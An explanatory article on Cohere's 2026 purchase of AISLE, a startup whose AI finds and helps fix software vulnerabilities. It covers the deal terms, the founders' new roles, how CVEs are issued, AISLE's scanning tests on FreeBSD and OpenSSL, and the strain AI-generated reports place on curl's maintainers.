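# Cohere's acquisition of AISLE, a company that finds software vulnerabilities with AI

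## Who are Cohere and AISLE, and what does AISLE look for?

Cohere is a Canadian AI company. AISLE is a startup in San Francisco and Prague whose AI system finds flaws in software and helps to fix them. On 15 October 2026, Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. Such a letter states that two parties plan a deal, and they usually sign it before the final contract. On 13 November, Cohere announced that it had completed the purchase.

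### How a flaw becomes a CVE

AISLE looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that someone could use to break its security. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. If a calendar program prints the wrong weekday, for example, nobody can use the mistake against anyone. But if the program lets people share a calendar with invited guests, and one of its pages never checks whether the visitor is on the guest list, anyone who finds that page can read a stranger's appointments. The program still runs smoothly, so its users may not notice the vulnerability.

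If a researcher or an AI system finds the missing check and the program's maintainers did not already know about it, the flaw is a zero-day. Journalists often reserve that term for flaws that attackers are already using, and the press release that introduced AISLE (2025) uses it in both senses. Cohere uses the broader sense when it describes AISLE's findings, so the zero-days it mentions need not have harmed anybody.

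The finder reports the flaw privately to a maintainer, a person responsible for the software project, so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. The maintainer decides which reports are valid and which fixes go in, and rejects many reports. The maintainer of the calendar program might find that the page shows only calendars whose owners had made them public, that someone else reported the same flaw last week, or that the bug is real but gives a stranger nothing of value. In this case, the maintainer tries the page, sees someone else's dentist appointment and accepts the report.

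The next step is a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The number comes from a CVE numbering authority, an organisation authorised to issue them within an agreed scope. Some large software projects are authorities for their own code. Meanwhile, the maintainer writes the missing check and makes sure that invited guests can still get in. The new version and the CVE entry usually appear together, and users can look up which versions have the flaw.

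Many entries also carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score is based on a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or some action by the victim, and how much the attacker could read, change or shut down. A stranger can reach the calendar flaw over the internet with no login and no help from the victim, and can read the data but not alter it. Under version 3.1 of the scoring rules, the flaw scores 5.3, or "medium", if the page shows only limited details, such as event titles, and 7.5, or "high", if it shows everything. The base score does not measure how likely anyone is to use the flaw. A CVE number alone does not indicate severity, and AISLE's public record consists largely of CVE counts.

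A published fix protects only those who install it. Every organisation that runs the calendar program still has to learn of the new version, test it with its other systems and install it. Security people call fixing vulnerabilities "remediation", and at a large company it often takes longer than finding them.

### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. All three studied at the University of Toronto, which is now a Cohere customer, according to the university's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage*. Gomez is chief executive and Zhang is chief technology officer. Cohere is based in Toronto and had more than 800 employees by the time it completed its purchase of AISLE, as the Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

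Cohere trains its own foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that developers use to build more specialised systems. Its products include Command, a family of models that generate text, and smaller models for searching a company's documents, transcribing speech and translating. It also sells North, a workplace platform where a customer's staff can set up AI agents and automate routine tasks. Its target customers are banks, telecoms companies, energy suppliers, hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies. According to BNN Bloomberg headlines, TD Bank, the telecoms company Bell and the province of Quebec have all made agreements with Cohere.

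Cohere is large for a startup. It had raised about US$1.6 billion by April 2026, and reportedly reached annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, of US$240 million in 2025, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Accounts of its 2025 fundraising differ slightly. *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation to accelerate enterprise efficiency*, published by PSP Investments, a Cohere investor, gives the figures in its title, while The Logic reports US$600 million at a US$7 billion valuation. Both name Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital as the lead investors, so these are probably two stages of one round.

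When someone uses a consumer chatbot, their text goes to computers that the chatbot company or its cloud supplier controls. For a bank's customer files or a ministry's drafts, this may be unacceptable or illegal. Cohere therefore offers private deployment, in which the customer runs the model in its own section of a cloud service or on machines in its own building. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to businesses, but their leading models stay on servers that they or their cloud partners operate.

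Some customers go further and keep their systems air-gapped, meaning the computers have no connection to outside networks. Military and intelligence agencies do this, as do some power station operators. Air-gapped systems can't use online AI services. They are also laborious to maintain, because someone has to carry in each new version of the software by hand.

Cohere sells what it calls sovereign AI, which a government or company can run under its own control without depending on a foreign provider. The phrase has a national and a corporate meaning, which are not quite the same. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, applied it to countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, which are trying to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Cohere's November announcement defined it in terms of organisations,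 which should keep ownership of their data, infrastructure and operations. A German hospital that runs a Cohere model on its own servers meets Cohere's definition and keeps its patients' records in the building, but it still relies on a company in Toronto for the next version of the model.

The two meanings do coincide for Canada's own government, which was an early supporter. It signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025. *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) presented the agreement as a chance to explore how sovereign AI could improve public services. Earlier in 2026, Cohere bought Reliant AI, which makes AI for drug companies, and agreed to combine with the German firm Aleph Alpha. Neither company worked mainly on security.

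### AISLE

Ondřej Vlček, AISLE's chief executive, is one of the best-known figures in Czech technology. He spent more than two decades at Avast, the Czech antivirus company, rising from intern to chief executive. After Avast merged with the American firm NortonLifeLock, he became president of the combined company, Gen Digital, according to The Next Web's *Avast’s former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day*. His co-founder Jaya Baloo, AISLE's chief operating officer, previously headed information security at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, then at Avast, then at the American security firm Rapid7. The third founder, chief scientist Stanislav Fort, came from AI research and had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability. All three now hold senior posts at Cohere.

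In *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE* (2026), Baloo told the podcast host Josh Bressers how the company began. As a head of security, she had grown tired of how long it took to fix a vulnerability after hearing of it. Her tools took time to detect the flaw, and then colleagues had to agree on whether it was real and how to fix it without breaking something else. The founders' original idea was that AI could speed up the whole process. Fort also wanted to build a new scanner, a program that searches code for flaws. Baloo objected ("dude, we don't need another scanner") because security chiefs already had more findings than they could handle. He built one anyway. By her account, it raised fewer false alarms than existing scanners and found flaws they had missed, which frightened her.

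This is a founder's story about her own company, but the published record is consistent with it. The launch release of October 2025 is mostly about remediation, and in its headline AISLE promises to drive customers' backlogs of unfixed vulnerabilities to zero. Cohere's announcement of October 2026 puts discovery first, and most of its praise is for the zero-days that AISLE has found, more than 500 by the companies' count.

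At the launch, Vlček argued that vulnerabilities need to be fixed faster. In a blog post quoted in SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities*, he wrote that more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 and that organisations took 45 days on average to fix even the critical ones. SecurityWeek compared this with a figure of five days for attackers to start using a flaw. Vlček had a product to sell, and such averages depend heavily on which flaws and organisations are counted. But the two figures are weeks apart, so attackers could still be faster even if both are quite inaccurate.

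AISLE called its product a cyber reasoning system. The term goes back to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, for programs that could detect, exploit and patch vulnerabilities in real time. The system searches a customer's software for zero-days and for publicly known vulnerabilities that the customer has not yet fixed. It covers both code the customer wrote and code taken from elsewhere, which makes up a large share of the total in most companies.

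SecurityWeek's list of flaws includes missing authentication, where a program fails to check who is making a request, much like the calendar page. It also includes race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and flaws in business logic, where each line of code does what its author meant but the rules together allow something they shouldn't, such as using the same gift voucher twice. Business logic flaws can be hard for older scanners to find, because those scanners search largely for known patterns of bad code and a faulty voucher rule may not match any of them.

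AISLE is known mostly for its work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It has searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers; OpenSSL, a library for encrypting network traffic; and curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks. AISLE can examine these projects without being hired, and their maintainers publish the vulnerabilities they accept, whereas a bank has good reason not to disclose vulnerabilities in its own systems. The public evidence on AISLE therefore comes largely from open-source projects, while its income presumably came from private customers about whom little is known.

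Neither the launch release nor Cohere's October announcement names a paying customer. In June 2026 AISLE introduced Snapshot, a version of its scanner that runs in a customer's private cloud, on its own premises or behind an air gap, so that the source code never leaves the customer's control. The Next Web described the target market as banks, defence contractors and government agencies whose rules forbid them to send code to an outside service. Cohere courts much the same buyers, and the two companies met through one. The Czech journalist Iva Brejlová reported in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize* that, according to Vlček, talks with Cohere began while they were working with a customer. Brejlová also reported that AISLE entered a partnership with a European Union agency to help secure a system for reporting vulnerabilities.

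AISLE's total funding is unknown. The Next Web noted in June 2026 that the company had not disclosed it or its valuation. The launch release names four angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies: Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models; Olivier Pomel, who runs the software company Datadog; and Aparna Chennapragada, a product chief at Microsoft. Their involvement shows that well-placed people in AI thought the founders worth backing, but not how much they invested or for what share. After the sale, Mareš (2026) recalled in *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje* that Vlček had no doubt at the time that AISLE would become a "unicorn", a private company worth at least a billion dollars.

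### How old is AISLE, and where is it based?

Cohere's announcement dates AISLE's founding to 2024. The Canadian Press wrote in October 2026, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, that Vlček had started the company "last year", meaning 2025. The Czech news agency ČTK also gave 2025, in Hospodářské noviny's *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka* (2026). The most likely explanation is in Brejlová's article, which says that AISLE officially came into being in 2025 after a year of work in secret. If so, the founders began in 2024 and went public on 16 October 2025, and the sources use different starting points. It is unclear whether "officially" refers to the company's registration or only to its launch.

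How fast AISLE seems to have worked depends on which date is treated as its start. Cohere counts the 500 vulnerabilities over AISLE's "first year out of stealth", meaning the year after the launch, but ČTK reported this as the first year of operation. If the work began in 2024, AISLE had been developing the system behind those results for about a year before the count started, and the company was roughly two years old when Cohere bought it.

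The sources disagree more openly about AISLE's location. BetaKit, in *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (2026), called the company Prague-based and said its "Prague headquarters" housed an engineering hub. The recruitment site Built In puts the headquarters in San Francisco and advertises jobs in Prague. ČTK described AISLE as an American startup with a development centre in Prague, while Brejlová called it a Prague startup. AISLE's own press releases are datelined "San Francisco and Prague", and The Canadian Press followed them in describing the company as split between the two cities.

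These descriptions would all make sense if AISLE were legally based in the United States and did much of its engineering in Prague, as ČTK's wording suggests. None of the reports cites a company register, so the legal seat is uncertain. The staff were more scattered than either label implies. A week after the launch, CzechTrade's *Czech Millionaire Ondřej Vlček Launches New Global Cybersecurity Venture Aisle* (2025) counted around 40 experts across the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Poland. By October 2026 there were about 50. In its October announcement, Cohere wrote only of expanding AISLE's "existing presence" in Prague and did not use the word "headquarters".

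## What did the companies agree, and what has happened since?

When Cohere announced the deal on 15 October 2026, the two companies had signed only a letter of intent. Cohere completed the purchase less than four weeks later. It did not disclose the price at either stage.

### What a letter of intent binds

Before writing a final contract, a buyer usually wants to see the seller's accounts, its agreements with customers and staff and, in a software business, proof that it owns its code. The seller is reluctant to show all this to someone who may only be curious. A letter of intent helps both sides by setting out the main points of the deal, often including a price or a way to calculate one, and a timetable for the checks and the drafting.

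Most such letters state that the commercial terms are not binding, so either side can withdraw if, for example, the buyer finds a problem in the accounts or the lawyers cannot agree on a contract. A few clauses usually bind from the day of signing. Both sides promise to keep what they learn confidential, and the seller often promises not to negotiate with other buyers for a month or more. A court may hold the parties to more than they intended if their words and conduct suggest that they had already reached a deal.

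The final contract settles what the letter leaves open. The price may fall after the checks. The seller gives warranties, which are promises about the state of the company, and the two sides agree who pays if one is false. They may also agree terms for keeping important staff. The buyer becomes the owner only at completion, also called closing, which may come after signing because the contract may depend on conditions such as a regulator's approval.

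When Cohere announced the AISLE deal, its merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha was at a later stage. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported on 16 September that the two companies had signed a merger agreement, pending regulatory approval. A merger agreement is normally a much firmer commitment than a letter of intent, but the AISLE purchase closed first. On 13 November, BetaKit described the Aleph Alpha merger as still in the final stages of completion.

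Cohere did not publish the AISLE letter with its announcement, so outsiders don't know whether AISLE had promised to negotiate only with Cohere or whether the letter contained a price.

### "To acquire" or "proposed"?

Cohere headlined its October announcement "Cohere to acquire AISLE", but the first sentence described "a proposed agreement to acquire" the company. The two are consistent, since "to acquire" in a headline can mean only that an acquisition is planned, though many readers will have taken it to mean that the deal was settled.

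The rest of the text is inconsistent in the same way. Cohere wrote conditionally that adding AISLE "would deepen" its presence in Europe, but it also wrote that AISLE's team "is joining Cohere" and used "will become" when naming each founder's new post. At the end, Cohere said it looked forward to "officially welcoming" the team.

This wording probably did not legally commit Cohere to anything beyond the letter. A press release is not a contract with the seller, and the word "proposed" meant that the purchase was not final. But backing out would have been embarrassing, because Cohere had announced jobs for all three founders and a new division for one of them to run. It would also have made AISLE's customers and any other potential buyer wonder what problems Cohere had found.

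Cohere is not always precise about the status of its deals. In WebWire's copy of the October announcement, Aleph Alpha is one of Cohere's "acquisitions", while on Cohere's own site it is a "partnership". In November, Cohere included the Aleph Alpha deal in the four transactions it had "completed" that year, but BetaKit reported the same day that the deal was unfinished. The word "completed" in a Cohere post is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In AISLE's case, the seller confirmed that the deal was complete.

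### Completion

The seller announced the completion first, in a LinkedIn post by Vlček. *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle*, Brejlová's article about the post, was online by 10 November, so the deal closed at most 26 days after Cohere made the letter public. Cohere announced the completion on Friday, 13 November, along with its purchase of cubic, a code review startup. Neither Brejlová nor BetaKit gave the exact closing date or mentioned a separate signing of the final contract. In small deals, the parties often sign and complete on the same day.

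This was quick, and the companies had probably done much of the checking before 15 October. According to Brejlová, Vlček wrote in October that the two teams had met through a customer and gradually found their technologies to be complementary. A company with about 50 employees and a short history also gives a buyer's lawyers less to review than an older, larger one.

It is unclear whether any regulator examined the purchase. Cohere's October announcement does not mention regulatory approval as a condition, and BetaKit mentioned such approvals that day only for Aleph Alpha. These omissions are weak evidence that no review took place. Many small purchases fall below the thresholds at which companies must notify a competition authority, but authorities do not publicise every review, particularly where foreign investment and national security are involved.

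The most recent account is an interview Vlček gave to the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny on 19 November. He said the founders had not wanted to sell right away, but the opportunity would not come again. He did not quite regard the sale as an "exit", because he was staying and could now do everything on a larger scale inside a larger company. In the startup world, an exit is when founders and investors turn their shares into money, so the sale may well have been one for investors with no job at Cohere.

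### The staff and the founders' new jobs

AISLE had about 50 employees and Cohere had more than 800, so the purchase enlarged Cohere's workforce by roughly 6 per cent. An AISLE spokesperson told BetaKit in October that all of AISLE's full-time employees would join Cohere. Cohere told Reuters the same, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka. Jeho start-up AISLE kupuje kanadský vývojář umělé inteligence* (2026). But Brejlová, drawing on AISLE's own statement, wrote that most of the team would move.

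The difference may be just loose phrasing, or AISLE may have been allowing for people who would turn down the job offer. In November, BetaKit again described a 50-person team joining Cohere, but did not say how many had accepted. Brejlová noted that Vlček did not say how many people the new division would employ.

AISLE's founders now work on separate tasks. Vlček is senior vice-president in charge of Cohere Cyber, the new unit that will sell security products and services. Of the founders, he has the job most like his old one at AISLE, although he now runs a division instead of a company.

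Baloo is Cohere's chief information security officer, responsible for protecting the whole company's systems and data. Her main work is defending Cohere, not selling to customers. She held this kind of post before she helped found AISLE. Brejlová reported in November that Baloo is also chief information officer, usually the person who runs a company's internal technology, but in its announcements, Cohere gives her only the security title.

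Fort, formerly AISLE's chief technology officer and chief scientist, is now Cohere's vice-president for AI security. He leads the company's AI security research and has joined the group that develops and trains its foundation models. According to AISLE's statement, he will work with Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder and technology chief, to connect security research to model training.

A subheading in Cohere's October announcement placed all three founders "within newly-formed Cohere Cyber", but by Cohere's own descriptions, only Vlček's job clearly belongs to the new unit. Baloo's job covers the whole company, and Fort's is partly in core model research. If the descriptions are right, Fort, who led AISLE's research, now divides his time between security and Cohere's general models.

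### The price and the form of payment

In October, Cohere did not immediately reveal the deal's value, structure or expected closing date, according to a Canadian Press report in the Winnipeg Free Press. When the deal closed, Cohere still gave no financial terms.

The Czech press has hinted at the deal's value. The day after the October announcement, Selix (2026), in *Vlčkův startup má přejít ke Cohere. Ve hře jsou miliardy*, speculated in the tabloid Blesk that the value could run into billions, but wrote that it was not yet known. In November, Mareš, who had spoken to the seller, called the sale a *miliardová* transaction, meaning one worth a billion or more, but gave no figure or currency.

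The price depends heavily on which currency Mareš meant. Czech journalists usually mean Czech crowns when they name no other currency. At the exchange rate in Hospodářské noviny's October report, which converted US$20 billion into 434.3 billion crowns, two billion crowns would be about US$92 million and nine billion about US$414 million. If Mareš meant dollars, the price was at least US$1 billion, which would make AISLE the "unicorn" that Vlček had predicted.

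Crowns seem more likely than dollars. Mareš recalled Vlček's prediction and then wrote that things had turned out differently, which would be a strange comment if AISLE had sold for more than a billion dollars. But he may only have meant that AISLE had not stayed independent. The best estimate is a price in the tens or hundreds of millions of US dollars, but it is weak because it rests on one adjective.

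Cohere could have paid in cash, its own shares or a mixture of both, and could have held back part of the payment until the founders had stayed for some years or met sales targets. It could afford to pay in cash, since BetaKit reported in November that Cohere had secured most of a C$7 billion funding round. But young technology companies often pay in shares, which saves cash and gives the new staff a reason to stay.

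If Cohere paid in shares, even a published price would be hard to interpret. The shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so their value depends on the latest estimate of what the whole company is worth. A 1 per cent stake would be worth US$70 million at Cohere's approximate 2025 valuation of US$7 billion, but US$200 million at the US$20 billion that Czech reports attach to its merger with Aleph Alpha.

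Investors' returns are unknown for similar reasons. Calculating an investor's return requires the price, the investor's share of AISLE and the amount invested, and AISLE had not disclosed its funding. Hospodářské noviny's caption to the November interview indicates, without giving amounts, that AISLE's employees will also benefit from the sale, presumably because they held shares or stock options.

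### AISLE's name, products and open-source work

Cohere's November announcement used the name AISLE for the company it had bought. The new business is called Cohere Cyber. Brejlová wrote about AISLE's time "as an independent company" in the past tense, and Vlček spoke of closing one chapter and opening another. Neither Brejlová nor BetaKit reported whether any product will keep the AISLE name, or whether customers can still buy the Snapshot scanner that AISLE introduced in June.

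For existing customers, much depends on how the deal was structured, which has not been disclosed. If Cohere bought AISLE's shares, AISLE remains the same legal entity with a new owner, and its contracts normally continue. A cautious customer, such as a bank or a defence contractor, may have negotiated a right to leave if AISLE changed hands. If Cohere bought only the software and other assets, it would generally have had to transfer the contracts, often with each customer's consent. The passage about customers in Cohere's October announcement lists improvements to what Cohere can offer and does not mention AISLE's existing contracts.

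Cohere made no promise about open-source work in October either, though it cited AISLE's findings in OpenSSL and curl as a reason for the purchase. It has a reason to keep searching such projects. It wrote that difficult security problems with verifiable answers could help it evaluate and improve its models, and open-source projects supply such problems, with maintainers who check the answers. But the searches take computing power and staff time, and Vlček's division now has to find paying customers.

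AISLE became a CVE numbering authority shortly before the sale, as Brejlová reported in October. That status belongs to a named organisation, so if Cohere retires the AISLE name or dissolves the company, the CVE catalogue's administrators will need to know who is responsible for the numbers AISLE has assigned.

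## What has AISLE said about how its system finds and fixes flaws?

AISLE has described its system in outline and kept the details private. At its launch in October 2025, it promised a system that "autonomously identifies, triages and remediates" vulnerabilities, in a sentence SecurityWeek quoted. Triaging means deciding which suspected flaws are real and which matter most. A year later, Cohere described systems that discover, validate and help fix vulnerabilities, according to a company profile in AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI models and applications*. Helping to fix flaws is a more modest claim than remediating them autonomously, and it fits the public record better.

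### From code to fix

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published in April 2026, gives the clearest list of stages: scanning, detection, triage and patching. (Mythos is an Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities.) The calendar program with the missing guest-list check can illustrate all four.

Scanning narrows a program's entire code, which may run to hundreds of thousands of files, to a shorter list of places worth a closer look. For the calendar program, that list might include the page that displays shared appointments. Detection examines one of those places and produces a suspected flaw, such as the page never checking who is on the guest list. Triage then tests whether a stranger can open the page and see anything private. If so, triage also estimates the flaw's severity. Patching proposes a change to the code to fix the confirmed flaw, here by adding the missing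 check.

According to The Next Web, one of AISLE's products, the Snapshot scanner, combines AI analysis of the code with AI-guided fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it malfunctions. Snapshot ranks the findings by their likely effect on the customer's business. AISLE claims that fewer than 5 per cent of the findings are false alarms.

If a vulnerability is already public, the system can skip discovery. In February 2026, AISLE described how it had handled one from 2021. The system gathered information about how attackers could use the flaw, analysed whether they could reach the affected code, and produced a tested patch. Checking whether attackers can reach the code can save a company a lot of work, because a flaw in library code that the company's software never uses can usually wait.

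AISLE also has a tool that examines pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has not yet accepted. According to Fort, the tool runs on pull requests to OpenSSL, curl and the AI agent OpenClaw. If the tool catches a mistake at this stage, the developer can fix it before the code reaches users, and nobody needs to issue a CVE.

### What "autonomous" covers

AISLE uses "autonomous" to describe how the software moves through these stages. People choose the targets, deal with the maintainers and decide which fixes go in.

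The best outside account of AISLE's staff at work is *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), which Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote when he published the company's audit of curl. He said several AISLE engineers had spent "a lot of time and energy" pointing their AI tools at the code, and he credited "a team of skilled humans" with backing up the findings. At least one of curl's vulnerability records lists a person, Joshua Rogers of AISLE, as the finder.

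The human work continues after AISLE sends a report. Stenberg expects whoever reports a flaw to answer questions, help agree on its severity, improve the patch with the maintainers and check the published description. This can take days, weeks or sometimes months.

It is unclear how many suspected flaws AISLE's engineers reject before a maintainer sees any. According to AISLE, it sent curl 29 findings in August 2026, and the project ruled only one a false alarm. The software is remarkably accurate if it produced only those 29, but if engineers picked them from, say, 300 candidates, much of that accuracy came from their review. Maintainers get the same reports either way, but the difference matters to a customer who wants to run the system without AISLE's staff.

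### Does the system matter as much as the model?

Fort wrote that AISLE had used a range of foundation models, including Anthropic's, and that the best choice varied widely from task to task. He argued from this that the specialised system around a model matters at least as much as the model itself, so widely available models can be good enough. AISLE calls this "system over model". Fort published the argument on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted access to it. AISLE had an obvious commercial interest in the claim because it was selling such a system.

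Part of the reasoning is that running a top model over all the code is expensive, so its operators have to guess which code is most likely to contain flaws. A cheap model can scan all of it. Its analysis will be weaker, but it may find a flaw in a file that the better model never scanned.

For his first test, Fort took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight smaller models. Most were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. All eight found a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Results varied on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One model worked out the whole problem, while another classed the code as sound.

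But finding the few relevant lines among millions is much of the work, and Fort had done that for the models and often given them hints as well. He acknowledged both limits and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested the models three times on each version, vulnerable and corrected. Of the six models with complete results, only one was right every time, and three called the corrected code vulnerable on every run. A model that calls all code vulnerable will catch every real flaw, so the perfect detection score was weaker evidence of the models' ability than it had seemed. Fort replied that this was why a model needs a system around it to catch its errors.

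A week later, Fort's *System Over Model* reported a harder test, in which nobody told the model where to look. AISLE ran nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple scanner it had built, on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. Model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and several smaller tests totaled less than US$100.

Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner reviewed its own results. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest more closely, with help from AI coding assistants. Some were real bugs. When Fort wrote, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another, which seemed to have been in the code for about 26 years. Fort did not say how many of the 30 to 40 were real bugs, or describe any check of the lower-ranked findings.

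In Fort's first post, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, but also wrongly flagged the corrected code as vulnerable in all three. In his second post, the same model, run inside nano-analyzer, found the flaw in two of three runs and never reported it in the corrected code. Since the model was the same, the system around it probably removed the false alarms, though it also led to one miss. This is decent evidence for the thesis, although three runs are very few and the two tests gave the model different amounts of code and guidance.

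The choice of model still mattered. Fort also tried nano-analyzer on an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught it in all three runs, while two cheaper versions caught it only once each. He had chosen this flaw because the scanner detected it more reliably than AISLE's other OpenSSL discoveries, some of which none of the models found. He expected nano-analyzer to miss many of AISLE's more complex findings too.

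Nano-analyzer therefore shows that cheap models can find some real flaws, but not how AISLE found its hardest ones. AISLE found those with its private system, and Fort didn't compare that system's results across different models in either post. The claim about widely available models also needs some qualification, because The Next Web reported that Snapshot can use AISLE's own security models as well as a customer's. "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow," wrote Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, in a comment that AISLE quoted.

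Outside researchers have had some success with the same approach. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports reproducing findings from the most advanced models and discovering new zero-days, using models that anyone could buy or download. One of those was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, however, which is neither small nor especially cheap. The security blogger clearbluejar tested models on a local machine and saw them find the FreeBSD flaw, but among many false alarms. An extra checking stage cut the false alarms from 30 to 5 and kept the real flaw, though this is easier to do when the researcher already knows which finding is real.

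Fort's cost comparisons are weaker. He said some models were hundreds of times cheaper than Mythos, but he compared prices per unit of text, which leave out the wages of the people who check the results, and he labelled his Mythos price "speculative". His claim about ability is narrower than AISLE's slogan might suggest. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he limited it to finding zero-days and did not claim to match Mythos at writing attacks or at general reasoning.

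### Who writes the fixes?

AISLE's fixes are easiest to trace in curl. According to Stenberg, AISLE employees had written "several dozens of commits", or recorded changes to curl's code, by October 2026. He did not say how many of these changes fixed a vulnerability, or how many began as a patch from AISLE's software. AISLE says curl began using its system to find flaws and propose fixes in February 2026, but 24 curl pull requests had already credited the company by then.

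AISLE found six of the vulnerabilities fixed in a June 2026 curl release, and AISLE (2026) reported that three of the patches came from its platform. Other people presumably wrote the rest. For one vulnerability that Rogers discovered, curl's records list Stenberg as the developer of the fix.

OpenSSL has adopted AISLE's patches too. Its January 2026 release fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found. AISLE says the project accepted its system's proposed patch in five cases (quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). Fort quoted OpenSSL's chief technology officer praising AISLE's "constructive collaboration throughout the remediation".

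Across the two releases, AISLE discovered eighteen flaws and contributed eight patches. These are the company's own figures, and it chose which releases to publicise, so its overall ratio of patches to discoveries may be lower. Still, OpenSSL and curl are demanding projects, and a patch that their maintainers accept is good evidence that the system can fix flaws as well as find them.

Stenberg has found that AI-written patches usually don't fix a problem completely, but he still asks people to send them because they help the maintainers understand the flaw and save them time.

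### Can maintainers keep up?

At its launch, AISLE promised to shorten remediation "from weeks to minutes". Software may well write a patch in minutes, but a maintainer still has to check it. In one of AISLE's own success stories, fixing a flaw in NASA's CryptoLib software took four days, which is still fast.

Curl has one full-time developer, Stenberg, and a group of volunteers. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that the project was receiving more than one security report a day in May 2026. This was double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports had also become much better, so the maintainers could not just throw them away. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could rest.

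On 24 October, Stenberg wrote in his regular newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that about ten new reports a day had arrived over the previous weekend and the days after it. He had spent most of the week sorting them, and the project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with.

The curl team decided that it could no longer handle all of this in private. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. It still handles high- and critical-severity reports in private. In recent years, the team had quickly judged more than 90 per cent of submissions to be below high severity, so the new policy moves most of the work into the open.

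Stenberg admitted that open reports give attackers slightly more time to use a flaw, so he limited the policy to less serious flaws. In return, he hopes that more people will help assess reports and check fixes before a release. At present, researchers with AI tools start looking for gaps in curl's fixes as soon as the project announces them. Stenberg did not expect each report to take less work, only that more people might share the work.

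Stenberg's team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE programme has an appeals process, so someone else could issue a CVE number for a real vulnerability that the team refused to recognise. Instead, the team is gradually raising the standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and treats the most far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

Fixes can overload a project as well. Curl received so many AI-assisted pull requests in the autumn, some of them poor, that it limited each contributor to two open ones at a time, whether or not the contributor uses AI. An AISLE engineer with ten good patches would have to wait for earlier ones to close before submitting the rest, however quickly the software had written them.

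AISLE adds to this load, since even an accurate report needs a fix and often a CVE. Stenberg nevertheless had "nothing but positive experiences" working with the company and wrote that it had helped curl fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. AISLE also reported 160 other bugs in curl and says the project has fixed all of them.

His experience with Anthropic's OSS Scanner was less positive. Open-source projects that sign up for this service receive AI-written reports that no person at Anthropic has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). On 5 November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Most of the reports therefore identified real bugs but overstated their seriousness. Some suggested patches were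 almost ready to use, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote.

The same gap between finding and fixing appears across many more projects in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of flaws its AI has found in open-source software. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026); Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

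VulnCheck's count probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have published fixes for. Only 217 of these are labelled "fixed" in the ledger. By the dashboard's figure, maintainers have fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, rather than about 4 per cent. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that the ledger omits flaws Anthropic's partners find and fix in their own products.

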